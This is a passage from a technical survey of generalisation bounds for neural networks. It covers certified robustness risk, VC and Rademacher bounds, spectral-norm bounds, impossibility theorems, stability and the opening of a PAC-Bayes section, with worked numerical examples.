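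If the sample contains no input with confidence of at least κ and robustness below a radius ρ, then such inputs make up less than a share ε of the population. If at least a share p_min of the population also has confidence of at least κ, then the share of those confident inputs with robustness below ρ is less than ε/p_min. With probability at least 1 − δ, both bounds hold simultaneously for every radius ρ and every confidence level κ up to a maximum determined by the sample.

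To cover every pair of κ and ρ, the sample must be large enough to include an input from every region of the form "confidence at least κ, robustness below ρ" that has probability ε or more. These regions lie in a plane whose coordinates are confidence and robustness, so the required sample size does not depend on the number of pixels, classes or weights. Blohm and colleagues limited the share of exceptions to 1% by setting ε = 0.0001, p_min = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, and needed 989,534 inputs. A single pair fixed in advance would need only about 53,000 inputs, provided none was a counterexample.

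The guarantee's meaning depends on how Blohm and colleagues measured robustness. An attack gives only an upper bound on the distance within which a network is robust, so for the largest network, with 9.5 million weights, the guarantee is that the same attack will rarely succeed within ρ. Linear bound propagation proves a distance within which the network is robust, but they used it only on MNIST networks, with a smaller sample of 31,635 inputs and a limit of 5%. Neither method checks whether the network's answer is correct.

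Blohm and colleagues did not have a million new images, so they made their samples by adding Gaussian noise to validation images. Their theorem for this case uses the total variation distance Λ, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The limit becomes (ε + Λ)/(p_min − Λ). With the values above, Λ = 0.005 is enough to raise it above 100%, and noisy copies of a few thousand images are likely to be much further from the population than that. The evidence that the method works is therefore empirical. In 211 of 230 trials on 40 networks, the limits were consistent with separate test data. The other 19 trials are 8% of the total, compared with the 1% that δ allows, although some may be due to chance in the test data. Several of them came from a single split of the data.

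### Random alterations of prompts

*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* applies a hold-out bound to random changes in a prompt, such as typing errors or different formatting. Each certificate guarantees that the model classifies a randomly altered version of one example correctly with probability at least 1 − φ. If s of m held-out examples have certificates, then with probability at least 1 − ψ the model is right on a new, randomly altered example with probability at least

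(1 − φ) · ( s/m − √( ln(2/ψ) / (2m) ) ).

The bracket is a lower limit on the share of new examples the method would certify, and the first factor is the success rate on those examples. The guarantee assumes the alterations do not depend on the example. The certificates use ranges estimated from sampled alterations.

The experiments held out only 30 of the 200 examples per task. With φ = 0.1 and ψ = 0.05, the margin is 25 points, so the guarantee could not exceed 68% even if all 30 had certificates. Binomial tail inversion would raise this ceiling to 81%. For the language model Qwen-3-8B with altered formatting, the average guarantee rose from 2.0% to 37.9% after a correction for the systematic shift that the alterations cause in the model's outputs.

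When alterations are random, the risk on unseen inputs can be bounded without certificates. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (Wang, Webb and Rainforth, 2021) defines a risk that averages over both inputs and random alterations, and reports that one altered copy per example often estimates it well enough. The classifier is either right or wrong on that copy, so the exact hold-out bound applies without the factor 1 − φ. Certificates are then useful mainly for guarantees about individual prompts. This method does not work against an adversary, because a random copy is very unlikely to be the worst one.

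### Why anyone would want a training-set bound

The hold-out bound is simple and nearly exact, so a training-set bound is worth using only if it has some other advantage. Langford's main argument for training-set bounds is that held-out examples cannot improve the classifier. He notes that for some learning problems, adding them to the training data would cut the risk from 50% to zero. This matters most when labels are scarce, as they often are in medicine. On small datasets, Langford compared a training-set bound for decision trees, which used all the data, with a hold-out bound, which used a fifth of it. The training-set bound was never vacuous, and it was sometimes better on the smaller datasets. Scarce labels are less of an obstacle for certificates, because the certified risk is at most the ordinary risk plus the probability that an input gets no certificate, and that probability can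 be estimated without labels.

A training-set bound also holds for all candidate networks at once, so developers can use it to choose between them, or minimise it during training, without using up a test set. It would cover a retrained network too, whereas a hold-out bound has to be computed again for each one. A tight training-set bound based on some property of the network could also help to explain why the network generalises, because it would show that this property is sufficient, whereas a hold-out bound shows only that the risk is low.

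The first objection to bounds based on training data is that a network can be much more robust on its training images than on unseen ones. Wang and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 network that resisted attacks on 97% of the training images but only 47% of the test images. Any valid training-set bound on its adversarial risk must add about 50 percentage points to the training error. Bounding certified risk this way also takes more computation, because it requires certifying CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images rather than its 10,000 test images.

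The arithmetic is even less favourable to training-set bounds. Suppose a developer has 60,000 labelled images and could hold out 10,000 of them, for a Hoeffding margin of 1.2 points at δ = 0.05. A training-set bound on all 60,000 matches that margin if the network is one of at most 20⁵, or 3.2 million, candidates fixed in advance. Specifying one of that many candidates takes about 22 bits, less than the 32 bits usually used to store a single weight. If training on the extra 10,000 images lowered the error by one percentage point, the training-set bound could give an equally good guarantee with up to 81 bits, the storage for about two and a half weights.

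## Why bounds from network size and weight norms exceed 100%

The training-set bound in the last example could allow about two and a half weights. ResNet18, a standard image network with 18 layers, has 11.7 million, with 2^(374 million) possible settings. With that many candidates and 50,000 training images, the union bound gives a margin of about 51, or an error limit above 5,000%. A useful bound must depend on something other than the number of weight settings. Two long-standing alternatives are the number of labellings a class of networks can produce and the sizes of the trained weights.

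### VC dimension and Rademacher complexity

Many weight settings give the same answers on a given sample, so counting answers instead of settings removes some waste. Take a problem with two classes. A sample of n inputs has 2ⁿ possible labellings, and a class H of classifiers may be able to produce only some of them. The VC dimension of H is the size of the largest set of inputs on which H can produce every labelling:

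d = max { m : on some set of m inputs, H produces all 2ᵐ labellings }.

For classifiers that divide a plane with a straight line, the VC dimension d is 3. A line can separate the corners of a triangle into two classes in all eight possible ways, but no arrangement of four points allows all sixteen.

On n inputs, with n at least d, the class can produce at most (en/d)^d labellings, which grows much more slowly than 2ⁿ. The union bound can use this count in place of the number of candidates, after a technical step that introduces an imaginary second sample of the same size. The result is

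risk ≤ training error + √( (8/n) · ( d ln(2en/d) + ln(4/δ) ) ).

Ignoring constants and the logarithm, the margin is √(d/n), where d is the VC dimension and n is the number of training examples. The VC dimension of a ReLU network grows at least in proportion to its number of weights W, so √(W/n) is an optimistic estimate of the margin. For ResNet18 and 50,000 images it is about 15, and even a margin of 1 is useless. Reducing it to 0.1 would take more than a billion labelled images. A more careful calculation would cap the margin at about 3.3, because the two samples together have only 2^(2n) labellings, but an error limit of 330% is also uninformative.

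Rademacher complexity measures the same kind of flexibility on the actual training inputs. Write the two classes as +1 and −1, and toss a fair coin for each input to get a random label σᵢ. The complexity is the average, over the coin tosses, of the best agreement that any classifier in H achieves with these labels:

Rad(H) = E[ max over h in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ].

A single fixed classifier scores 0, and a class that can fit every labelling scores 1. In the earlier guessing contest, the best of 1,000 guessers made about 34 mistakes on 100 examples, so the complexity of that group is about 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in H satisfies

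risk ≤ training error + Rad(H) + 3√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

If Rad(H) is close to 1, the bound is close to 100% or above it, even for a network with no training errors.

### Networks that memorise random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) based an experiment on this definition in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced all the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones and trained standard networks without changing the learning rate or any other setting. The table shows the results for networks trained without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or altered copies of the images.

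| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1.65 million | 100% | 9.8% | 85.8% |
| AlexNet | 1.39 million | 99.8% | 9.9% | 76.1% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 100% | 10.5% | 52.4% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1.21 million | 99.3% | 10.6% | 50.5% |

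Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on the true labels. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of more than a million random labels from 1,000 classes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the Rademacher complexity of such networks is probably close to 1. They also prove that a two-layer ReLU network needs only 2n + k weights to fit any labelling of n inputs, where each input consists of k numbers. For CIFAR-10 that is about 103,000 weights, a sixteenth as many as the small Inception network has.

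Any bound that depends only on the architecture, the training images, their number and the training error has the same value for both Inception runs, because the runs agree on all of these. With random labels the risk is 90%, since nothing predicts a random label better than chance. Such a bound, if it is valid for every population, must therefore be at least 90% for both runs, although the network trained on true labels gets only about 14% of test images wrong. The last column also shows that the number of weights explains little, since the network with the most weights has a test accuracy 33 points below Inception's.

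Regularisation, meaning measures that discourage overfitting, does not explain the difference. Two such measures, weight decay and random cropping, together raised Inception's test accuracy on true labels from 85.8% to 89.1%, so most of its ability to generalise did not depend on them.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why we cannot attribute generalisation to training reaching only a small, simple part of the class. If the reachable networks formed a simple class, a network with a risk of 90% would also have a high training error, but the networks trained on random labels had almost none. The explanation can work only if the measure of simplicity depends on the labels. One option is to measure the size of the weights that training produced, since memorising random labels may require larger weights.

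### The spectral-norm bound

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the approach with a linear classifier. Its VC dimension equals the number of input dimensions p, so the VC bound fails when p is much larger than the number of training examples n. But if the classes lie far from the boundary relative to the spread of the data, another bound applies that does not depend on p.

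Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, extended this to deep networks. Here the margin of an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. For any margin γ > 0, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

risk ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most γ) + Õ( B·C / (γ√n) + √( ln(1/δ) / n ) ).

The symbol Õ hides constants and logarithms. B is the typical length of a training input (the root mean square), and C is the spectral complexity of the network. For L layers with ReLU activations,

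C = s₁ · s₂ · … · s_L · ( Σ (bᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3) )^(3/2).

The spectral norm sᵢ is the largest factor by which layer i's weight matrix can stretch a vector, so the product of the sᵢ is the simple Lipschitz estimate from the section on certificates. The term bᵢ is computed from the difference between the weight matrix and a reference matrix chosen in advance, such as zero or the initial weights. It is the sum of the lengths of that difference's rows, one row for each unit in the layer.

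The bound must use the ratio C/γ because margins change with the scale of the weights. Multiplying the last layer by 10 multiplies every margin by 10 without changing a single answer. With a zero reference matrix, C also grows by a factor of 10, so the ratio stays the same. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that a bound with γ in the denominator but without C would be invalid, because anyone could shrink it by scaling up the weights.

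The proof replaces the infinite class of networks with a finite list, chosen so that every network in the class gives nearly the same outputs on the training data as some network on the list. Bartlett and colleagues build the list layer by layer. An approximation error in one layer's output can grow by a factor of sᵢ in each later layer, which is why the bound contains the product of the sᵢ. Larger norms therefore require a finer, and so longer, list. The length of the list then limits the Rademacher complexity.

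### Where the spectral-norm bound becomes loose

If each of 18 layers has a spectral norm of 2, the product of the norms is 2¹⁸, or about 262,000. Suppose each layer has 512 units with incoming weights of equal length, and the reference matrices are zero. The second factor in C is then at least 1,728, so C is at least 453 million. For CIFAR-10 images, the length B is about 30. With γ = 10 and n = 50,000 images, the term B·C/(γ√n) is about 6 million, or 600 million percent. Reducing it to 1, or 100%, would take about 2 × 10¹⁸ images.

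The product can greatly overstate the network's real sensitivity, as the earlier example of layers that undo one another showed. But the bound can exceed 100% even when the product is small. Orthogonal layers, which make Lipschitz certificates possible, have a product of exactly 1, yet for 18 such layers with 512 units, the second factor rises to about 39,000 and the term is about 525 if the margin stays at 10. Using the initial weights as the reference would help only to the extent that training had left the weights near them.

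A spectral norm also measures the most a layer can stretch any input, and real inputs rarely point in the direction of greatest stretch at every layer. If each of 18 layers has norm 2 but typically leaves the length of real inputs unchanged, the typical stretch over all 18 is a factor of 1, while the product of the norms is about 262,000. Bartlett and colleagues asked whether an average measured on data could replace the worst case. Ledent, Mustafa and colleagues (2019) adapted a method for doing this in *Norm-based generalisation bounds for multi-class convolutional neural networks*. They say earlier versions either required smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU, or added a factor that becomes very large when any unit's input is close to zero.

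Their bound also counts each filter in an image network only once. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at many positions, but the 2017 bound treats each application as separate weights. This can add a factor of about 32 for a filter applied at 32 by 32 positions.

These bounds are also loose because they cover every network with the given norms, including those that no training run would produce. Bartlett and colleagues proved that, for the class of ReLU networks whose product of norms is at most r, the Rademacher complexity grows at least in proportion to r. This class includes networks whose layers all stretch the same direction by the maximum amount. A better proof therefore cannot remove the product from a bound for the whole class, and later impossibility results go further.

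The norms also keep growing during training. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, continues to fall as the scores get larger, even when the network already classifies every training image correctly. In an experiment with AlexNet on CIFAR-10, Bartlett and colleagues found that the product of norms kept rising after the generalisation gap had levelled off, but that the product divided by the margin fell.

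This cancellation depends on how the network is trained. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, tracked the path norm while training ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images. The path norm adds up the products of squared weights along all routes from input to output. With the Adam optimiser, it rose from about 0.01 to 1, and its ratio to the margin rose too, even after training accuracy had reached 100%. With stochastic gradient descent (SGD) at the same learning rate, both the norm and the ratio slowly fell after that point.

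*Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (Yi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) addresses another source of slack. One way to prove a spectral-norm bound is to add random noise to the weights and require that the scores change by less than γ/4 with probability at least one half. The more noise the network tolerates, the smaller the bound. Previous proofs used the same amount of noise for every weight, so the most sensitive weights limited the noise for all of them. Yi and colleagues allow more noise where it does less harm, taking account of structure such as shared filters. They recover several earlier bounds as special cases and prove others that are comparable or tighter. But the paper reports no experiments and its bounds still depend on spectral complexity, so nothing in it suggests that they fall below 100% for a standard network.

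### Computed values

Bartlett and colleagues used their bound to compare margin distributions instead of calculating an error limit. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) calculates error limits for ordinary trained networks that hold with 99% confidence, using a newer norm-based bound that Galanti and colleagues published in 2023.

| Network and dataset | Test error | Norm-based bound on the risk |
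|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 0.50% | 3.1 × 10⁸ % |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 5.84% | 3.8 × 10²¹ % |

This bound also shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training images. If the norms and margins stayed the same, it would take about 10³⁹ times as many images to bring the CIFAR-10 value down to 100%. Bazinet and colleagues attribute the large value to the growth of the norms during training with cross-entropy. The network's depth must also contribute, because the formula multiplies together the number of inputs per unit in each layer and includes the square root of that product. If each unit in 17 layers takes input from nine positions, that factor alone is 3¹⁷, or about 130 million.

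A generalisation term above 100% cannot support any claim about robustness on unseen inputs. Adding it to a certified error of 40% gives an error bound above 140%, which is as uninformative as the bound without the certificates.

### Whether the measures rank networks correctly

Dziugaite and colleagues describe a standard defence of vacuous bounds, that their constants are poor but their formulas capture the right dependencies. If so, a network for which the formula gives a lower value should generalise better, and developers could use the formula to compare networks even if the value itself meant nothing.

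In encouraging early results, Bartlett and colleagues found that normalised margins were larger for MNIST than for CIFAR-10 and much smaller for random labels than for true ones. But the same measure made CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, look as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels, even though networks can learn CIFAR-100 and can't learn random labels.

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) ran a much larger test in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They trained 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10, using every combination of three values for each of seven training settings. Nearly all the networks fitted the training data almost perfectly, but their generalisation gaps differed widely. They computed each measure's Kendall rank correlation with the gap, which is 1 if the measure orders every pair of networks correctly, 0 if it does no better than chance and −1 if it gets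 every pair wrong.

| Measure | All settings varied | Only depth varied |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.54 | −0.91 |
| Distance from the initial weights | −0.26 | 0.53 |
| VC dimension | −0.25 | −0.91 |
| Number of weights | −0.18 | −0.91 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| Best sharpness measure | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| True gap plus random noise of 2 points | 0.71 | 0.72 |

A correlation of −0.54 means that the spectral-norm bound ranked about 77% of pairs of networks in the wrong order. Depth explains much of this, because extra layers add factors to the product, but the deeper networks in this study had smaller gaps. The sharpness measures did better. They depend on how far the weights can move before the training error reaches 10%, an idea closely related to PAC-Bayes bounds.

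Dziugaite and colleagues looked at the worst case, because averages can hide systematic failures. They compared 24 measures on over 1.6 million pairs of training runs, on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers. The two runs in each pair differed in one setting, such as depth or learning rate. Every measure predicted the wrong direction for all random seeds in at least one comparison. Some bounds based on weight norms even increased with more training data, although most measures predicted the effect of more data correctly. Failing a measure for one bad comparison is harsh, but it is reasonable for a formula that is supposed to explain generalisation, and a developer cannot know in advance which comparisons will fail.

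The path norm had the best record among the norm-based measures, so Zhang and Louis examined it more closely. With SGD, it was about 10⁵ for a training set of 100 images and fell steadily as the set grew. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was about 0.1 and showed no consistent trend as the set grew. Reducing Adam's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raised it to between 10⁵ and 10⁶. Changing the optimiser or learning rate barely affected the test error.

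Zhang and Louis also prove that the problem extends beyond particular experiments. In many modern networks, normalisation layers cancel the scale of the weights. For such networks, they construct two training schedules that produce exactly the same classifier at every step, while the weights under one become orders of magnitude larger. The risk is the same under both schedules, so if a bound that depends on weight size gives two different values, the larger one must be loose.

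A PAC-Bayes measure that changed little between Adam and SGD also failed to track the difficulty of the data. It gave almost the same values for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, although their test errors were far apart. The measure that did track difficulty uses the probability that a network with random weights would fit the training labels, which Zhang and Louis estimate with an approximation for very wide networks. The resulting bound was below 100% and ranked the three datasets correctly. Because it does not depend on the trained weights, it cannot distinguish a good training run from a bad one with the same architecture and data.

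## What a tight bound would need, and which kinds cannot exist

Several theorems since 2019 have shown that some kinds of generalisation bound cannot be tight, however they are proved. Wasteful proofs may therefore not be the only reason that norm-based bounds are loose. The theorems also help to show what a tight bound would need.

### A classifier that generalises although uniform convergence fails

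The bounds based on network size and weight norms rely on uniform convergence, which means that training error and risk are close for every classifier in a class at once. In the usual two-sided form, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample S,

|risk of h − error of h on S| ≤ ε for every h in the class.

In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) first noticed that such bounds can get worse with more data. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, one image per step, until 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell roughly as 1/n^0.43, where n is the number of training images, while the spectral-norm bound and a closely related bound grew at least as fast as n^0.68. Sixteen times as many images would therefore divide the test error by 3.3 and multiply the bounds by at least 6.6. This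 problem was less severe when each step used a larger batch of images.

Excluding every network that training would never produce can still leave a bound useless. Nagarajan and Kolter constructed an example in which this happens even for the smallest class this approach allows, which contains only the classifiers that the training algorithm produces from typical samples of the population.

In the example, a few numbers in each input carry the signal, which is a fixed vector for one class and its negative for the other. The remaining D numbers are Gaussian noise, and their squares sum to about 32. A linear classifier starts with all its weights at zero and takes one gradient step. Its weights are then the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1. The table shows the classifier's scores for n = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000, where a positive score means a correct answer.

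| Input | Contribution of the signal | Contribution of the noise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training input | 4 | 32, give or take 1 | about 36 |
| New input | 4 | 0, give or take 1 | about 4 |
| Training input with its noise reversed | 4 | −32, give or take 1 | about −28 |

The noise in a training input adds 32 to its score because the weights contain that noise. The noise in a new input is unrelated to the weights and adds almost nothing. The classifier therefore gets every training input right and only about one new input in 25,000 wrong, but it misclassifies every training input when its noise is reversed.

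Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed sample S′ is exactly as likely to occur as S. A uniform bound may fail on a share δ of samples, but they must be the same samples for every classifier. With δ = 1%, at most 2% of samples are excluded or have an excluded reversal. For nearly all the others, the bound must cover the classifier trained on S and hold for that classifier on S′. The classifier's error on S′ is 100% and its risk is almost zero, so ε must be almost 100%.

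Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units. They trained it in the ordinary way to separate two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. As the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points, the test error fell roughly as 1/√n. They then moved every training point to the nearest place on the other sphere and swapped its label. The network misclassified all of these points, even when there were about 60,000. They conjecture that stochastic gradient descent generally finds class boundaries that are simple on a large scale but distorted close to the training points, where new inputs rarely fall.

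On the reversed sample, the error is far above the risk, which does not matter if we only want an upper bound on the risk. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their argument would not apply to a truly one-sided bound, although they show that it does apply to existing PAC-Bayes bounds. They also leave open whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with explicit regularisation such as weight decay.

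In 2020, Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro avoided the problem for a model of linear regression with noisy data by requiring uniform convergence only for predictors with zero error on the given sample. They showed that this explains why the smallest-norm solution that fits the data predicts well. The condition would exclude the pairing of the classifier with the reversed sample in the example above. A blog post on the result, *the other paper that killed deep learning theory*, reports that later one-sided bounds have had little practical success for deep networks.

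### Estimating the risk from the network and its training set

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves limits on generalisation bounds that apply however a bound is proved. It starts from the fact that a tight bound is also an accurate estimate of the risk. Conversely, adding ε to an estimate that is accurate to within ε gives an upper bound that is at most 2ε too high.

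A class of classifiers is estimable with accuracy ε if some formula, computed from the trained classifier and its training set, is within ε of the risk with high probability. This must hold for every training algorithm and for every population that some member of the class classifies perfectly. If the class has VC dimension d and the sample size n is at most d/2, provably no formula can estimate the risk more accurately than to within about 1/8, or 12.5 percentage points. Networks with millions of weights trained on 50,000 images are well within this range.

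To see why, take d inputs that the class can label in every possible way, all equally likely to occur, and let coin tosses decide their true labels. The sample reveals at most half of the labels. Now compare two training algorithms that both fit the sample perfectly:

- One algorithm happens to favour the true labelling and returns it whenever it fits the sample. Its risk is 0.
- The other picks at random among all labellings that fit the sample. It is wrong on about half of the unseen inputs, so its risk is about 1/4 or more.

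Given the sample, the true labelling is equally likely to be any of those that fit it. The sample and trained classifier therefore have the same joint probability distribution under both algorithms, and so does the result of any formula computed from them. An estimate of 1/8 is off by at least about 1/8 for both algorithms. Any other formula can do better for one algorithm only by doing worse for the other. Its failure rates for the two add up to about 100%, so it fails at least about half the time for one of them.

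The inputs in this argument could be real photographs. Gastpar and colleagues suggest taking an image dataset and training on half of it. The labels, however, are artificial and have no connection with what the images show.

### When the formula can use the training algorithm

A formula can be tighter if it also depends on the training algorithm. For an algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the same classifier, for example, the training error is an excellent estimate of the risk. But Gastpar and colleagues prove that when there is too little data to learn every population in a collection, an algorithm that learns some of them well may have no bound that is tight for the whole collection.

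Their main example uses parity functions. A parity function on strings of d bits selects some of the positions and returns 1 if an odd number of the selected bits are 1. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all strings, so if all strings are equally likely, the risk of a parity classifier is either 0 or 1/2.

Suppose an algorithm assumes that only the first n of d positions matter, where n is less than d, and receives n examples. Each example is a linear equation whose unknowns are which of the n positions the function selects. When n is large, these equations have exactly one solution about 29% of the time. The algorithm then fits the data perfectly whether or not its assumption is true. The risk is 0 if the assumption is true and 1/2 if a later position also matters. Because the training data look the same in both cases, the estimate with the smallest worst-case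 error is 1/4, which is off by 1/4 either way.

For every algorithm with a bias of this kind and every formula, some parity function makes the estimate wrong by at least 1/4 on at least 14% of samples. The share of samples rises to at least 32% for deterministic algorithms when n is at least 6. In a similar problem with eleven classes, the estimate is wrong by about 0.45 on at least 40% of samples, which is hardly better than guessing.

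Neural networks can represent parity functions, and a few specially designed networks can learn suitable subsets of them. Parity is still a poor model of image labels, because changing one selected bit always changes the parity, while changing one pixel almost never changes what a photograph shows. A robustness guarantee already assumes that small changes do not alter the correct label. That assumption rules out parity functions if the threat model allows single bits to change, but it does not rule out random labels on inputs that are far apart.

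Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?*, study average performance over a collection of populations, rather than the worst case. Let n be the number of training examples and d the VC dimension. They show that if n is at most √d/10, then for any algorithm that favours a particular set of classifiers whenever one of them fits the data, there are collections on which every formula's estimate is off by at least 1/4 with probability at least 1/6. This condition is restrictive, because with 50,000 training images it requires a VC dimension of at least 250 billion.

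They also relate the existence of tight bounds to a conditional variance. If a population is drawn at random from the collection and a sample is then drawn from it, many populations could have produced that sample, and the trained classifier may have a different risk under each. A tight bound exists only if this variation is small. In the parity example, risks of 0 and 1/2 are equally likely, so the standard deviation is 1/4. The condition almost restates the problem, since the best estimate is the average risk given the sample and the variance is its expected squared error. It does not show how to calculate a bound for a particular network.

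### Stability and leave-one-out estimates

Stability is the best-studied property that can make a training algorithm's risk possible to estimate. An algorithm is uniformly stable with constant β if removing any one example from any training set changes the expected loss on any input by at most β. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out that this definition does not restrict the kind of classifier, so stability can work where uniform convergence fails.

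Feldman and Vondrak (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, reduced the margin in the resulting bound from (β + 1/n)·√(n ln(1/δ)) to √((β + 1/n) ln(1/δ)), ignoring constants. For n = 10,000, β = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, the margin falls from 217% to 22%. *Algorithmic Stability I* (2026) gives a version in which part of the margin depends on the variance of the loss, which is small when the risk is low.

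Uniform stability is too strict for ordinary deep networks because it must hold for every possible training set, including one with random labels. An Inception network that memorised random labels had a large generalisation gap, and a gap that large would almost never occur if training were uniformly stable with a small β. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) makes the same objection to stability bounds that ignore the data. According to *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026), stability analysis has had only limited success with deep networks.

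Feldman, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events*, use a milder condition that concerns only typical samples from the population at hand. They analyse the leave-one-out estimate, which trains the classifier n times, each time without one of the examples, and counts how often it errs on the missing example. Let γ be the average share of the population on which removing one example changes whether the classifier is right. If the order of the training examples does not matter, then

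mean squared error of the estimate ≤ 1/(2n) + 3γ.

This is useful for the nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, whose training error does not indicate its risk. Removing one training point can change the predictions only for inputs closer to it than to any other training point, and on average these make up 1/n of the population. So γ is at most 1/n, and the mean squared error of the leave-one-out estimate is at most 3.5/n. For 10,000 examples, its root-mean-square error is therefore at most 1.9 percentage points.

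The theorem applies to the probability of any event that depends on the training data, not only to ordinary errors, so leave-one-out could also estimate certified risk. However, for the small MNIST networks that Le and Cao trained, changing the random seed would typically change the certified share by about 30 percentage points. If leaving out one image disturbed training as much as a new seed does, γ would be at least 0.3 and the bound on the mean squared error would be about 0.9, which is too large to be useful.

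Leave-one-out would also require training a network 50,000 times on CIFAR-10. Gastpar and colleagues show that tight bounds exist for algorithms that are stable enough when several examples are removed at once. For such an algorithm, one can train only once on most of the data, test on the rest, and use stability to extend the result to a network trained on all the data.

Feldman and colleagues avoid retraining in another way for classifiers that combine a base classifier with a memory of exceptions. Such a classifier has no training errors because it memorises every example that the base classifier gets wrong. They estimate its risk as the share of training examples that occur only once in the sample and are misclassified by the base classifier. This estimate is accurate if the class of base classifiers has a VC dimension well below n.

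### An event whose probability no method can estimate

Feldman and colleagues also give a simple example, similar to the guessing contest described earlier, in which every estimator fails, even one built with full knowledge of the selection procedure. Suppose 1,025 forecasters each make a yes-or-no prediction every day. One is always right, and the others are each independently right half the time. After ten days, an analyst picks the forecaster with the best record, taking the first on the list if there is a tie, and wants to know how likely this person is to be right tomorrow.

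There is a 37% chance that exactly one of the guessers also has a perfect record. The chosen forecaster is then equally likely to be the expert or the guesser, so the probability to be estimated is either 1 or 1/2. The best estimate is 3/4, which is always off by 1/4. With n days and 2ⁿ + 1 forecasters, the mean squared error of any estimator is at least 1/64 in the worst case, or a typical error of 12.5 percentage points. More days do not help if the number of forecasters grows at this rate. But once the analyst has chosen a forecaster, new predictions from that forecaster would soon show whether they are the expert or a guesser.

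The example needs exponentially many forecasters, but the problem does not depend on this. Feldman and colleagues construct another event, with only 2n² possible inputs, for which every estimator has a mean squared error of at least 1/576. They leave open exactly which events can be estimated.

### Which bounds the theorems cover

Gastpar and colleagues think their theorem about the classifier and its training set covers most well-known bounds, including those based on VC dimension, Rademacher complexity, weight norms, margins and sharpness, as well as PAC-Bayes bounds with a fixed starting distribution. They acknowledge that others may disagree, for example because a particular bound does not meet the theorem's definitions.

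A more practical objection is that nobody needs a bound to be tight for every population. If a valid bound gives 10% for a particular network, the risk is at most 10% with the stated confidence, however loose the same formula would be for coin-toss labels. When the bound is loose, the user will usually see a large number. This objection is convincing for anyone who wants a guarantee for one network. The theorems matter more to researchers who want one formula to predict how well any network will generalise on any task, because the theorems show that no such formula exists without further assumptions.

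Gastpar and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new bound state the populations or algorithms for which they expect it to be tight. They add that some existing bounds are tight because they depend on both the population and the algorithm, but do not show which properties made learning succeed. They consider such a bound about as informative as a validation set.

### What a tight bound has to bring in

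The training error and the size of the network are not enough for a tight bound. It also needs at least one of the following:

- *An assumption about the population.* Real labels are not coin tosses, and a bound can take advantage of this. It is much safer if only the tightness of the bound depends on the assumption. A false assumption then produces a large number, whereas if the validity of the bound depends on it, the limit may be wrong without anyone noticing.
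- *A property of the training algorithm.* Stability is the main candidate, but someone has to prove or measure it for the algorithm that produced the network. For deep networks this is still difficult.
- *A starting point that depends on the data.* PAC-Bayes bounds charge for the distance between the trained weights and a starting point. Choosing that point with part of the training data can make the distance much shorter. The bound would still be loose for coin-toss labels, since the first part of the data contains no information about the labels of the rest.
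- *Extra data.* Labelled hold-out data give a nearly exact bound for any population. Unlabelled data are less powerful. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* describes a remarkably precise way to estimate a network's test error from them, but it cannot work for every population. In the coin-toss argument, the distribution of the inputs is already known, so more unlabelled inputs would not reduce the error of 1/8.

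## PAC-Bayes bounds for networks with random weights

The union bound applies the same penalty term, ln M, to each of M candidates, and a deep network has so many candidates that this term is too large for the bound to be useful. PAC-Bayes bounds start from a probability distribution over the weights and use a penalty that grows with how far training moves that distribution. Researchers used these bounds to obtain the first error limits well below 100% for networks with more weights than training examples.

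### Prior, posterior and KL divergence

The method uses two distributions over the weights. The prior Q₀ must not depend on the data used to compute the bound. Training produces the posterior Q, which may depend on the data in any way. These names come from Bayesian statistics, but Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (*Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, 2020) point out that Q does not have to follow from Q₀ by Bayes' rule. The random network draws new weights from Q for each input it classifies. Its training error and risk are averages over these draws.

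The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far Q has moved from Q₀:

KL(Q‖Q₀) = average over w drawn from Q of ln( q(w) / q₀(w) ),

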